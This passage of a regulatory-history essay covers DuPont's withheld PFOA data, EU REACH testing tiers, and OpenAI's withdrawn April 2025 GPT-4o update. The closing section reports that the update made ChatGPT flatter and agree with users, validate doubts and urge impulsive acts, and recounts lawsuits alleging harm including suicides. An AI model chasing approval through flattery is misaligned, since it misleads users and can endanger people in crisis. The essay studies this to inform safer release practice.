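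DuPont's handling of the results looks worse than the results themselves. In 1978 its doctor found raised liver enzymes almost four times as often in workers near Teflon production as in a comparison group. DuPont had two laboratories check the samples, and both found similar patterns. But they defined "normal" differently, and DuPont adopted the wider definition, under which most of the worrying results counted as normal.

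A survey of eight pregnancies among exposed workers followed. Two of the babies had defects of the eyes or face, and a third baby had PFOA in its umbilical cord blood. Eight pregnancies are too few to show that PFOA caused the defects, but the results were a good reason to investigate. DuPont moved women out of the exposed jobs and told employees in 1981 that it knew of no evidence that PFOA had caused birth defects at the company. It promised to investigate further because of 3M's results in rats.

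Some evidence was public. In 1980, 3M's medical director published a paper reporting fluorinated chemicals in workers' blood, though he concluded that the chemicals had done no harm. During the 1980s, other researchers published animal studies showing liver damage. But regulators lacked the evidence about people, especially those who had never worked at the plant.

### The EPA's case against DuPont

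Under the Act, a company that obtains information reasonably supporting the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment must "immediately inform" the EPA, unless it knows the EPA already has the information. The company first judges whether the risk is substantial, and the EPA can't easily tell when a company has failed to report one. Unreported AI incidents are similarly hard to notice.

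The EPA learned of the 1981 blood results and the contaminated tap water from Bilott. On March 6, 2001, he sent the agency documents he had obtained while suing DuPont on behalf of the plant's neighbors. The EPA had asked DuPont in 1997, under the plant's hazardous-waste permit, for "known toxicological information" on PFOA, but DuPont left the blood results out of its reply.

The agency began its case in July 2004 and eventually alleged eight violations. Besides the blood results, the tap water and the incomplete reply, the alleged violations covered blood tests on 22 neighbors and three rat studies of other fluorinated chemicals. Twelve of those neighbors had 15.7 to 128 parts per billion of PFOA in their blood, compared with a US average of about 5.

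In its memorandum on the settlement, the EPA calculated the maximum penalty for withholding the 1981 results alone:

- 5,709 days at $25,000 a day = $142,725,000
- 1,495 days at the later rate of $27,500 a day = $41,112,500
- total = $183,837,500

In December 2005 the EPA settled all eight counts. DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million and to spend another $6.25 million on research into how its products break down and on chemistry teaching in local schools. DuPont told ENR, a construction magazine, that it admitted no liability.

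The EPA accepted so much less because it might have lost. DuPont argued that the human data merely confirmed animal results it had already submitted. If a judge had agreed that withholding the data did not directly disrupt the EPA's work, the agency's penalty policy would have cut the maximum to $6.1 million. A judge might also have counted only the last five years, leaving at most $16.6 million, or thrown the claim out as too old. An EPA program had weakened the agency's position on the tap water. It ran between 1991 and 1996 and let companies settle past failures to report, but its terms were so confusing that the judge could not tell whether they covered DuPont's water data.

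Given those risks, the settlement was reasonable, but it was small compared with DuPont's revenue from PFOA. Gaber and colleagues cite a 2005 DuPont filing that put this revenue at $1 billion a year. The whole penalty equaled less than four days of that revenue, and even the theoretical maximum for the blood results would have equaled less than ten weeks. Revenue isn't profit, so the penalty was a greater burden than this comparison suggests. Still, the EPA had found that DuPont gained much less by not reporting than it paid in the settlement. That is plausible if the gain includes only what DuPont saved by not preparing the reports. The greater benefit was probably being able to keep using PFOA for years without restrictions.

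The EPA expected the penalty to deter others. It was the largest administrative penalty in the agency's history, and companies had sent in significantly more risk information since the case began. But by 2017 DuPont had agreed to pay $670.7 million, about 65 times the EPA's penalty, to settle more than 3,500 personal injury claims. Those claims depended on evidence that PFOA had made people ill, which nobody had collected when the EPA settled its own case.

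### The C8 Science Panel

DuPont funded *The C8 Health Project* as part of its settlement of a class action by the plant's neighbors. The project enrolled 69,030 people in 2005 and 2006. People qualified if they had drunk contaminated water for at least a year from one of six water districts or from private wells nearby, or had worked or gone to school in those districts. Each received $400 for filling in a long questionnaire and giving blood. The typical level of PFOA in their blood was 32.9 parts per billion, about six times the usual American level.

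The C8 Science Panel, three epidemiologists whom both sides had accepted, used this information to decide whether each disease they studied had a "probable link" with PFOA, meaning that a connection among the residents was more likely than not. If they found a link, DuPont could not deny in court that PFOA was capable of causing the disease in these residents, and otherwise residents could not sue over that disease. Both sides therefore had strong reasons to want a competent study.

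A blood test in 2005 could not show how much PFOA someone had carried in 1985, so the researchers reconstructed each person's exposure:

1. They estimated how much PFOA the plant had released into the air and the Ohio River each year.
2. They modeled how it spread through air, soil and groundwater into each source of drinking water.
3. They matched the results to where each person had lived and what water they drank.
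4. They calculated how much PFOA would have built up in the person's blood, allowing for its slow removal, and compared their estimates with the actual blood tests.

*Design, Methods, and Population for a Study of PFOA Health Effects* (Winquist, Lally and colleagues, 2013) describes interviews with residents and plant workers between 2008 and 2011. The researchers checked the illnesses people reported against medical records and disease registries.

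PFOA exposure in the Ohio Valley varied widely between water districts, so researchers could compare people who had lived similar lives but drunk different water. Trans fats had been hard to study because nearly everyone ate them. Between 2011 and 2012, the panel found probable links between PFOA and six conditions: kidney cancer, testicular cancer, ulcerative colitis (an inflammatory bowel disease), high blood pressure in pregnancy, thyroid disease and high cholesterol.

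The study had weaknesses. A probable link is a lower standard than scientists usually require before saying that a chemical causes a disease. The survey could not interview people who had already died, and nobody had counted everyone who was eligible. But *Serum Perfluorinated Compound Concentration and Attention Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder in Children* reports participation of around 80% among current residents, which is high. Volunteers did not know their PFOA levels when they joined, so those levels could not have influenced their decision to take part.

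Some associations in the data are hard to believe. *Inverse association of colorectal cancer prevalence to serum levels of perfluorooctane sulfonate* found less colorectal cancer among people with more PFOA and PFOS in their blood. PFOA might protect against this cancer, or illness or treatment might have changed the blood levels. The panel therefore needed estimates of past exposure as well as a single blood test.

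Few studies of a chemical's effects on the public have been as thorough, but the results came 60 years after DuPont began using PFOA and 30 years after its pregnancy survey. The public water supply had no filters until 2007, two decades after DuPont found that the tap water exceeded the company's guideline. An earlier study would have had fewer years of illness to count, but the EPA could have ordered filters without waiting for cancers to appear.

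### Exposure after the phase-out

3M stopped making PFOS in 2002, and US manufacturers had eliminated PFOA from their emissions and products by the end of 2015. Gaber and colleagues report that more than 90% of pregnant women in the United States are still exposed to the two chemicals.

Part of the reason is how slowly the body removes PFOA. If a person takes in no more of it, the level in their blood after *t* years is:

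level = starting level × (½)^(*t* ÷ half-life)

With the EPA's half-life of 4.4 years, a resident with the typical 32.9 parts per billion would need about 12 years to reach the national average of 5, and the neighbor with 128 would need about 20. In 1994, DuPont estimated a half-life of 1.5 to 3 years, which would shorten the 12 years to between four and eight.

But people do take in more, because PFOA remains in soil, groundwater and landfills, and other fluorinated chemicals in carpets, clothing and food wrappers can break down into it. Stopping production slows the buildup in the environment but hardly reduces what is already there. Water companies can filter out PFOA at their customers' expense, but must then dispose of the used filters.

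Testing before sale is more valuable for persistent chemicals than for most food ingredients. Americans' intake of trans fats fell as companies changed their recipes, but reformulating a product does not remove the PFOA already in a river. Chemists can also test whether a substance breaks down without knowing which diseases it might cause, so persistence could serve as an early warning.

### GenX, the replacement

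DuPont replaced PFOA in Teflon production with GenX, a PFAS with a shorter chain. The EPA reviewed GenX as a new chemical and allowed it in 2009 on condition that DuPont capture nearly all of it. In 2017 people in and around Wilmington, North Carolina, learned that GenX was in their drinking water. The chemical came from a plant upstream on the Cape Fear River owned by Chemours, which DuPont had spun off in 2015.

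GenX leaves the body much faster than PFOA, which is an improvement, but it too persists in the environment, and it damages the livers of laboratory animals at low doses. In April 2024 the EPA limited it to 10 parts per trillion in drinking water, compared with 4 for PFOA. The two limits don't show how much safer GenX is, because the EPA set the PFOA limit near the lowest concentration that laboratories can reliably measure. GenX may well do less harm than PFOA did, but it was still a regrettable substitution, because it left another persistent and toxic chemical in people's water.

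Regulating one chemical at a time encourages such replacements. A new chemical can look safer simply because fewer people have had time to study it.

### One chemical at a time, or the whole class

In *The EU approach to PFAS (“forever chemicals”)* (2026), the European Court of Auditors says there are about 10,000 PFAS, of which companies make and use more than 1,400. At the minimum pace set by US law, the EPA would need 210 years to evaluate those 1,400 one by one. Regulating PFAS as a class would avoid this delay and stop companies from replacing a banned PFAS with a closely related one.

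The objection is that PFAS differ widely. Some stay in the blood for years and others for days or weeks. Some are gases, and others are solids whose molecules are too large for the body to absorb easily. Teflon is a PFAS and is largely inert in a frying pan at normal cooking temperatures, although a 1973 experiment found that the fumes from an overheated pan killed quail and parakeets. Manufacturers also use PFAS in medical devices and computer chips, where a worse substitute could cause deaths or large financial losses.

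These differences are a good argument for exemptions, but a weaker one against restricting chemicals because they persist. The history of Teflon shows that a finished product can be harmless even though making it causes harm. A sensible compromise is to restrict the class and let companies apply to keep particular uses, which puts the burden of proof on them.

### Limits on drinking water in the United States

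The EPA has revised how much PFOA it accepts in drinking water as evidence has come in. In 2016 it advised that drinking water contain no more than 70 parts per trillion of PFOA and PFOS. In 2022 its interim advice for PFOA was 0.004 parts per trillion, which is 17,500 times lower. The first enforceable national limits came in a 2024 rule, which set 4 parts per trillion for PFOA and the same for PFOS. DuPont's guideline in the 1980s had been 1 part per billion, 250 times the 2024 limit.

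The rule also limits GenX and two other PFAS, known as PFHxS and PFNA, to 10 parts per trillion each. For mixtures of these three and a fourth, PFBS, it uses a "hazard index", which adds up each chemical's concentration as a fraction of a reference level:

index = GenX/10 + PFHxS/10 + PFNA/10 + PFBS/2,000

The index must not exceed 1. Water with 6 parts per trillion of GenX and 6 of PFHxS would meet both separate limits but fail the mixture test, because 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. This method accounts for people's combined exposure while treating the chemicals differently.

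In May 2026 the EPA proposed to drop the index and the three limits of 10, and to give water systems until 2031 instead of 2029 to meet the limits for PFOA and PFOS. *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards* (Jones, 2026) reports that neither proposal was final by November 21. The agency says it broke the rules on public comment when it set the limits it wants to remove. In January a federal appeals court declined to strike down those limits on that ground without a full hearing, according to *PFAS in Drinking Water*, a tracker kept by Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program. The court heard arguments in September.

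If the proposal succeeds, the United States will limit PFOA in drinking water but not GenX, the chemical that replaced it. This matters particularly in North Carolina, where about 3.5 million people drink water containing PFAS (Weston, *EPA withdraws environmental guidelines designed to stop PFAS from entering drinking water*, 2026). The EPA may also remain short of company data. Two former officials say the administration has stalled a survey of which industries discharge PFAS (PBS News, *Trump administration stalled a survey of PFAS in wastewater*, 2026).

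### The proposed restriction in Europe

The EU is considering restricting almost all PFAS. Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Norway submitted the proposal in January 2023. It covers making and selling any PFAS that does not fully degrade, for any use (de la Flor Tejero, 2026, *ECHA's update on the REACH restriction on PFAS*). ECHA, the European Chemicals Agency, received more than 5,600 comments in the first consultation.

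The European Chemicals Agency's committee on risk favored a full ban on PFAS, according to the law firm Linklaters, because the danger grows as the chemicals build up in the environment. The agency's committee on social and economic effects preferred a ban with exemptions for particular uses. Its draft opinion also recommended temporary exemptions for eight sectors that neither committee had examined in detail, including machinery, printing and explosives. The temporary exemptions would keep industry running, but they would also let companies in those sectors continue using PFAS before anyone had finished checking the risks.

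Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction* reports that the second committee adopted its final opinion on November 19, 2026, more than five years after the process formally began. Legislation should follow in early 2027, according to Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026). Sweden plans to ban PFAS in everyday products sooner. Enforcement may be harder than agreeing on the text, since the European Court of Auditors found that a third of EU countries don't check compliance with the PFAS restrictions already in chemicals law.

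## The EU rule that chemicals need safety data before sale

In the 1970s, US law let 62,000 chemicals stay on the market without tests that might have shown which were dangerous. The EU also had a long list of old, poorly studied chemicals, and it later made companies responsible for supplying the missing data. Its *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), known as REACH, requires companies to register any chemical, old or new, they make or import in amounts of a tonne or more a year. A separate article of the regulation, titled "No data, no market", bars companies from making or selling a chemical they have not registered as required.

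REACH stands for registration, evaluation, authorization and restriction of chemicals:

1. Registration: The company sends the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) a dossier on the chemical's properties, uses and hazards, with advice on handling it safely. ECHA has three weeks to check that nothing is missing. If it raises no objection in that time, the company can start production.
2. Evaluation: ECHA examines some dossiers in more depth and decides whether companies should carry out the further tests they propose. National authorities investigate chemicals that may pose a risk, which can lead to demands for more data.
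3. Authorization: Companies need permission to use certain "substances of very high concern", such as some carcinogens. They must show that they adequately control the risks, or that the benefits outweigh the risks and no suitable alternative exists.
4. Restriction: The EU can limit or ban a chemical if its risks call for action, as it is considering for PFAS.

REACH puts more of the burden of proof on companies, but not all of it. To register a chemical, a company must produce evidence, but it doesn't have to convince anyone that the chemical is safe, because ECHA doesn't approve it. To get an authorization, the company must make that case. To restrict a chemical, the authorities must assess the risk and justify the limits, which can take years, as it has for PFAS.

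In the US, the EPA must reach a finding on each new chemical but can't count on getting a standard set of test results, so the US system's strengths are almost the opposite of the EU's.

### More tests as production grows

REACH requires more data from companies that make or import more of a chemical, because volume gives some indication of how much may reach people and the environment. Each row in the table adds to the requirements above it.

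| Tonnes a year | Main additional information | What the company submits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Physical properties such as melting point; irritation and skin allergy; mutations in bacteria; short-term toxicity; effects on water fleas and algae; how easily the chemical breaks down | Results |
| 10 to 100 | Genetic damage in mammalian cells; a 28-day toxicity study; screening for reproductive harm; short-term toxicity to fish | Results and a chemical safety report |
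| 100 to 1,000 | A 90-day toxicity study; harm to fetuses; long-term effects on aquatic life; buildup in fish | Proposals for any missing tests |
| 1,000 or more | Harm to fetuses in a second species; a larger study of fertility and offspring; long-term effects on life in soil and sediment | Proposals for any missing tests |

Even the top tier doesn't automatically include a lifetime cancer study like the ones on Red No. 3. ECHA can require one if many people are exposed and earlier tests give reason to suspect the chemical causes cancer.

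ECHA's *Steps to gather information for low tonnage substances* (2017) uses the example of a solid organic chemical that a company makes in amounts of less than 10 tonnes a year. Suppose that this chemical is new and sells well:

- **0.8 tonnes a year:** The company doesn't have to register it.
- **6 tonnes:** The company has registered it, with the basic tests in the first row.
- **40 tonnes:** The company adds the 28-day study and the other tests in the second row. It also writes a chemical safety report. If the chemical proves hazardous, the report must estimate people's exposure and explain how to control the risk in each use.
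- **300 tonnes:** The company proposes a 90-day study and other longer tests. For tests on vertebrate animals, outsiders have 45 days to send in existing data that might make them unnecessary. ECHA then decides.
- **2,000 tonnes:** The company proposes the tests in the last row.

This resembles staged release, since the company has to learn more about the chemical as more of it reaches the market. It also makes testing more affordable. A €200,000 study adds about €33 to the cost of each kilogram if the company makes 6 tonnes that year, but only 10 cents if it makes 2,000 tonnes.

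However, companies can sell a chemical before testing is complete. When production reaches a new tier, the company must immediately tell ECHA what further information it needs, but it can generally keep selling in the meantime. In the top two tiers, "no data, no market" requires only a testing plan for the longer tests, so a company can sell the chemical before it has the results. People may therefore use hundreds of tonnes of a chemical before anyone finds a harm that only a 90-day study would reveal.

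The tiers also apply to each company separately. If 12 companies each sell 9 tonnes of the same chemical, the total is 108 tonnes, but none of them has to provide the data required at 10 tonnes, let alone 100.

Volume is also only a rough guide to exposure. Five tonnes of an ingredient in a product with 50 million users comes to 100 milligrams per user, while 2,000 tonnes of a chemical that reacts inside sealed equipment may reach almost no one. REACH reduces the requirements for chemicals that are kept under strict containment and used up in making other chemicals, but it has no equally simple way to raise them for a small-volume chemical that reaches millions of people.

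### Deadlines for chemicals already on sale

REACH came into force in June 2007 and gave companies between three and a half and 11 years to register existing chemicals:

| Deadline | Existing chemicals, by amount per company per year |
|---|---|
| December 1, 2010 | 1,000 tonnes or more; 100 tonnes or more if very toxic to aquatic life with possible long-term effects; 1 tonne or more if in the top two categories for causing cancer, mutations or reproductive harm |
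| June 1, 2013 | 100 tonnes or more |
| June 1, 2018 | 1 tonne or more |

The schedule set the earliest deadlines for chemicals made or imported in the largest volumes and for some with the worst known hazards. It was a form of grandfathering, but with firmer deadlines than the FDA set for Red No. 3. A company that missed its deadline could not make or import the chemical until it registered, so companies had a strong reason to finish on time. By the last deadline, they had registered more than 20,000 chemicals.

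Registration did not always produce safety information, though. REACH Online's *Annex VII* explains that existing chemicals in the lowest tier needed only physical and chemical data unless they met certain criteria meant to identify likely hazards. For the rest, a company could supply measurements such as melting point and density without doing any new toxicity tests. This saved small producers some money, but the criteria relied partly on predictions about poorly studied chemicals.

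REACH also exempts polymers, the long-chain molecules that make up plastics, from registration. Companies generally still have to register the smaller molecules from which they build a polymer. The exemption covers Teflon, which is a polymer.

### A complete dossier can contain poor data

ECHA's initial check does not cover "the quality or the adequacy of any data". A company that fills in the required parts of the dossier can therefore get a registration number even if its tests were unsound or its conclusions wrong.

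Companies usually submit summaries of their studies rather than full reports. They must indicate whether an experienced assessor has reviewed the information, but they choose the assessor. A summary can hide problems in the data. For example, DuPont's final classification of its workers' liver tests counted most of the worrying results as normal, so a reviewer who saw only that classification would have had little reason to object.

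Companies can also use alternatives to animal tests, such as computer models or data from a similar chemical. This is often sensible, and REACH allows new tests on vertebrates only as a last resort. But data from another chemical is useful only if the two are similar enough. A company that wants to avoid an expensive study has an incentive to exaggerate the similarity, and the three-week check doesn't assess whether the company's claim is justified.

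ECHA looks at quality later, in its compliance checks. REACH originally required it to check at least 5% of the dossiers in each tier, and the EU raised this to 20% in 2020. Both ECHA and Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) have found that many dossiers lacked required data or gave poor reasons for leaving tests out. If ECHA had checked only 5%, chosen at random, a company with a bad dossier would have had a 95% chance of avoiding a check. ECHA can improve on those odds by targeting bad dossiers, but only if it can tell which ones are likely to be bad before checking them.

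REACH does better than the US law on disclosure, which mattered in the PFOA case. Companies must include in their dossier all the relevant information they have, even beyond the standard tests, and update it when they learn of new risks. The duty extends to risks of which a company "may reasonably be expected to have become aware", so it can't escape the duty by not looking for them.

### Too many gaps, or too much expense?

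When the European Commission proposed REACH in 2003, it estimated that the law would cost industry and its customers €2.8 billion to €5.2 billion and might bring €50 billion in health benefits over 30 years. The Commission based the €50 billion on an assumed reduction in disease. The actual benefit is hard to measure because REACH applies across the EU, so there is no comparison group like the New York counties without trans fat bans.

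Environmental groups want REACH to cover more chemicals. The Commission planned to require more information on polymers and on chemicals made in amounts under one tonne, but the European Environmental Bureau accused it of considering delays to both in *CEFIC asks included in Commission's proposals shared during CARACAL 54 meeting* (2025). Cefic is the European chemical industry's main trade association.

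Scientists have also criticized REACH for assessing chemicals mostly one at a time. The Brussels Times' *EU urged to tackle 'invisible' chemical risks with new regulatory factor* (2026) describes a proposal to treat people's total exposure as a "risk cup" that several chemicals fill together. Suppose people are exposed to three chemicals at 80%, 30% and 10% of their safe limits. Each chemical passes on its own, but if their effects add up, they fill 120% of the cup.

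One remedy is a "mixture assessment factor", which tightens the limit for every chemical. With a factor of 2, the first chemical would have to fall from 80% of its old limit to 50%, and the total would drop to 90%. But if people were exposed to five chemicals at 40% each, all five would pass, although the total would be 200%. A large enough factor would prevent this, but would also restrict some chemicals that contribute almost nothing to the total.

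The scientists instead propose dividing the space in the cup according to how much each chemical contributes to the risk. This is fairer and wastes less, but regulators would need to know what else people are exposed to. EU law doesn't require either method, as Lorusso (2026) notes in *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?*

Industry complains about cost and complexity. The law firm Linklaters warns in *Simplification of EU Chemicals Regulation* that producing the data for a registration may bring "material costs". These weigh most on small firms, which have fewer sales to spread them over. The tiers in REACH offer some relief, and companies that sell the same chemical can submit data jointly and share the cost. Companies must also share existing studies on vertebrate animals, which saves money and reduces animal testing. Sharing does little for a small firm whose chemical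 nobody else makes.

In February 2025, Cefic published a ten-point plan to simplify REACH. According to pinfa, a trade group for makers of flame retardants, the plan emphasizes regulating chemicals by their risk and not only their hazards. That makes sense for a dangerous chemical that stays inside a factory. It works less well for persistent chemicals such as PFOA, because by the time regulators have measured people's exposure, they may no longer be able to reverse it.

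Closing the gaps would also mean more animal tests, at least where the alternatives are unreliable. The best first step is probably to check more of the dossiers that companies have already submitted. This would show which missing studies matter, and it would cost careful companies much less than a new round of tests for everyone.

### The revision that the Commission dropped

In 2020, the Commission promised to revise REACH. It produced a draft in September 2025, but its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the quality of planned laws, rejected it on September 26. Agence Europe's *Member States call on European Commission to review REACH regulation* reports that in October the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, had no timeline for a new version.

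On April 27, 2026, Roswall told members of the European Parliament that there would be no proposal for a full revision of REACH. The National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reports that she thought it would be wrong to reopen the law when companies need legal certainty. It also describes growing pressure from EU governments, notably Germany's.

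Chemical industry groups supported the decision to drop the revision and civil society groups opposed it, according to Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026). One of the critics, Corporate Europe Observatory, counted 93 meetings between the Commission and industry and 14 with civil society. This shows that industry had better access, but not that the meetings changed the outcome. The decision also had a disadvantage for industry, because a change to the authorization procedure now looks unlikely. In May 2025 a Commission vice-president had promised "fewer individual authorisations" and more general restrictions, according to Agence Europe.

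The Commission can still amend the technical annexes without the Parliament's involvement. According to the National Law Review, the Commission could probably use this power to demand more data on low-volume chemicals, but not to make companies register polymers. CDX's *No REACH Revision for Now* (2026) reports that the Commission also plans better controls at the EU's borders. These would help companies that pay for testing compete with importers that don't. Lorusso wrote that, as of September 1, 2026, it was still unclear which of its earlier ideas the Commission would pursue.

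## The ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025

REACH requires more tests as a company sells more of a chemical. A chatbot update can go out to every user within two days, which leaves little time to learn from the first users. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The update made ChatGPT flatter people and agree with them far too readily, and OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

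Researchers call this fault sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. OpenAI explained what had happened in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, in more detail, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on May 2, 2025. It acknowledged that the model had also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

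### A reward for pleasing users

To make an update, OpenAI first trains the model on examples of good replies. The model then writes its own replies, and OpenAI scores them with several "reward signals", such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Further training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. The update made other changes too, including better use of what ChatGPT remembers about each user. OpenAI thinks that the changes each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

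A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose that training combines two signals, with a weight *w* on user feedback:

score = (1 − *w*) × main signal + *w* × user feedback

Suppose also that a candid reply gets 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 from users, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. These numbers are invented, but they show how the preferred reply can switch:

- with *w* = 0.2, the candid reply scores 0.72 and the flattering one 0.66
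- with *w* = 0.4, the candid reply scores 0.64 and the flattering one 0.72

### What the tests showed

OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it:

| Test | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of tasks in math, coding and chat, plus personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | The impressions of experienced staff who spent time talking to the model | Some thought it "felt" slightly off |
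| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users who got the new version | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI also runs safety evaluations that can block a release. At the time, these mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and some covered replies to questions about suicide and health.

OpenAI then had to decide whether a few testers' unease was reason enough to hold back an update with good scores. It released the update, and later said this was "the wrong call". The software developer Simon Willison thought the company's biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and the user trial over the experts (Willison (2025)).

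The decision was less reckless than it looks in hindsight. The testers had complained about tone and style, but nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy. A company that stopped every update a tester found odd might release very few. But neither of OpenAI's accounts gives an urgent reason for the release, so the company could have taken another week to find out what felt wrong.

None of the tests OpenAI used when deciding on releases measured sycophancy, even though the company knew about the risk. Its published principles for model behavior discourage sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the problem in GPT-4o for some time. It also had research under way on emotional reliance, but that had not produced a release test either. The early studies of Allura Red had a similar gap, since researchers weighed the rats but did not track their behavior.

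The user trial could not fill the gap, because it measured approval, which the model's latest training had rewarded. More users would not have helped. The rule of three shows how a small trial can miss a rare harm, but this fault was common. A trial on 10 million people would probably have just measured more precisely how much users liked being flattered.

Users also rate replies too early. Someone who asks whether to quit a job can give an encouraging reply a thumbs-up within seconds, but may need months to find out whether the advice was good. In its first account, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

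### From release to withdrawal

The update lasted less than a week:

- **Thursday, April 24:** OpenAI starts the release.
- **Friday, April 25:** It completes the release and begins monitoring usage and feedback.
- **Sunday, April 27:** The fault is clear. Late that night OpenAI changes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery.
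- **Monday, April 28:** It starts to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that "the last couple of" updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", as Wccftech's *OpenAI pulls back ChatGPT update after users flag overly sycophantic behavior* reports. If an earlier update was also at fault, users took longer to expose the problem than these dates suggest, and the version OpenAI restored may have had a milder form of it.

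Even so, the update was withdrawn quickly. Users noticed the flattery soon after the update's release, just as the children who ate orange candy in 1950 fell ill soon after eating it. Users could read the flattery and compare it with the previous week's replies. OpenAI could also replace the product everywhere in a day, which no maker of PFOA could do. But it could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice, and neither account estimates how many people had acted on it.

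OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It said it would let behavioral problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a release even when the scores looked good. It also planned an "alpha" phase for volunteers and said it would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

OpenAI's promise to block releases matters most, because a new test for sycophancy won't catch other faults that nobody has thought to measure. The alpha phase is likely to help less, since the volunteers may enjoy flattery too. All these commitments are voluntary, like the food companies' pledges on dyes.

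### Lawsuits as a safety signal

OpenAI also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus of its safety work. Some of these users talk to it for months. If ChatGPT gradually deepens their distress or draws them away from other people, neither they nor OpenAI may notice.

The most visible signals of such harm have come from lawsuits. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. Lawyers filed seven more suits that November on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The lawyers allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative, according to Remember Who Did What, a Japanese website that tracks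 incidents at technology companies. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing them.

More suits followed in 2026:

- In June a mother alleged that the chatbot's design had led to her daughter's death (CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*).
- In July a man with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT had driven him deeper into his delusions (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*).
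- In October eight states sued, alleging that ChatGPT harms children and that OpenAI misled parents. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits that month, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.
- Also in October, the parents of a woman with epilepsy alleged that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

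These are allegations, and their number is a poor measure of how common the harm is. Lawyers choose which cases to bring, and publicity attracts more cases, much as media coverage affected the number of complaints about aspartame.

The cases are better documented than most reports about food, because a chat log records exactly what ChatGPT told someone and when, while nobody can reconstruct everything that a heart patient ate 20 years ago. The log can show that a reply was dangerous, but usually not what the person would have done without it, because suicide and psychosis have many causes. The epilepsy case may be easier to judge, since doctors know that stopping anti-seizure medicine can be fatal.

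### OpenAI's estimates

In October 2025 the company published its first estimates of how many users show signs of distress, in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Altman had said that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*, so the shares convert as follows:

| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
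|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some users show more than one kind of sign, so adding up the rows would count them more than once. The figures also cover only one week, so the number of people affected over a year is probably higher.

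OpenAI warns that such rare conversations are hard to count. Its detection system can't find most of them without raising some false alarms, and even a low rate produces many false alarms among 800 million people. Suppose 400,000 users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and the system finds 80% of them, or 320,000. If it also wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else, that adds about 240,000 people. The total is about 560,000, the same as in the table, but 43% of those people would be false alarms.

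Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT caused the distress. Some people have psychosis or suicidal thoughts whether or not they use a chatbot, and a service with 800 million users will include many of them. People may also turn to ChatGPT because they are already in distress and have nobody to talk to. To estimate ChatGPT's effect, researchers would need to know how often the same signs appear in similar people who don't use it. The estimates do show that a small increase in risk would affect many people, which is a good reason to check for such an increase.

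OpenAI had meanwhile updated GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o, with help from more than 170 clinicians. The company estimates that the update cut the share of replies falling short of its standards by 65% to 80%. On deliberately difficult conversations about mental health, 92% of the new version's replies met those standards, up from 27%. These results describe the model's replies, not how its users fared. The standards are also partly a matter of judgment, since the clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of replies.

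The company also used what it learned to add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests it runs before releasing future models.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested, and within days it restored the model for paying customers. In January 2026 it gave 15 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13. OpenAI (2026) explained, without mentioning the lawsuits, that newer models offered similar warmth and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) estimates in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that this is about 100,000 people.

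More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save GPT-4o, according to Small (2026) in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*. Many of the objections were personal. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analyzed nearly 1,500 posts from the week in August when the model first went offline, and 22% described it as a companion, according to IANS's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion as OpenAI retires GPT-4o*. Other users objected on principle. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to" (*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, 2026). *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted more than 57,000 posts by theme and found that about one in ten concerned users' rights and AI governance, and some discussed the notice period.

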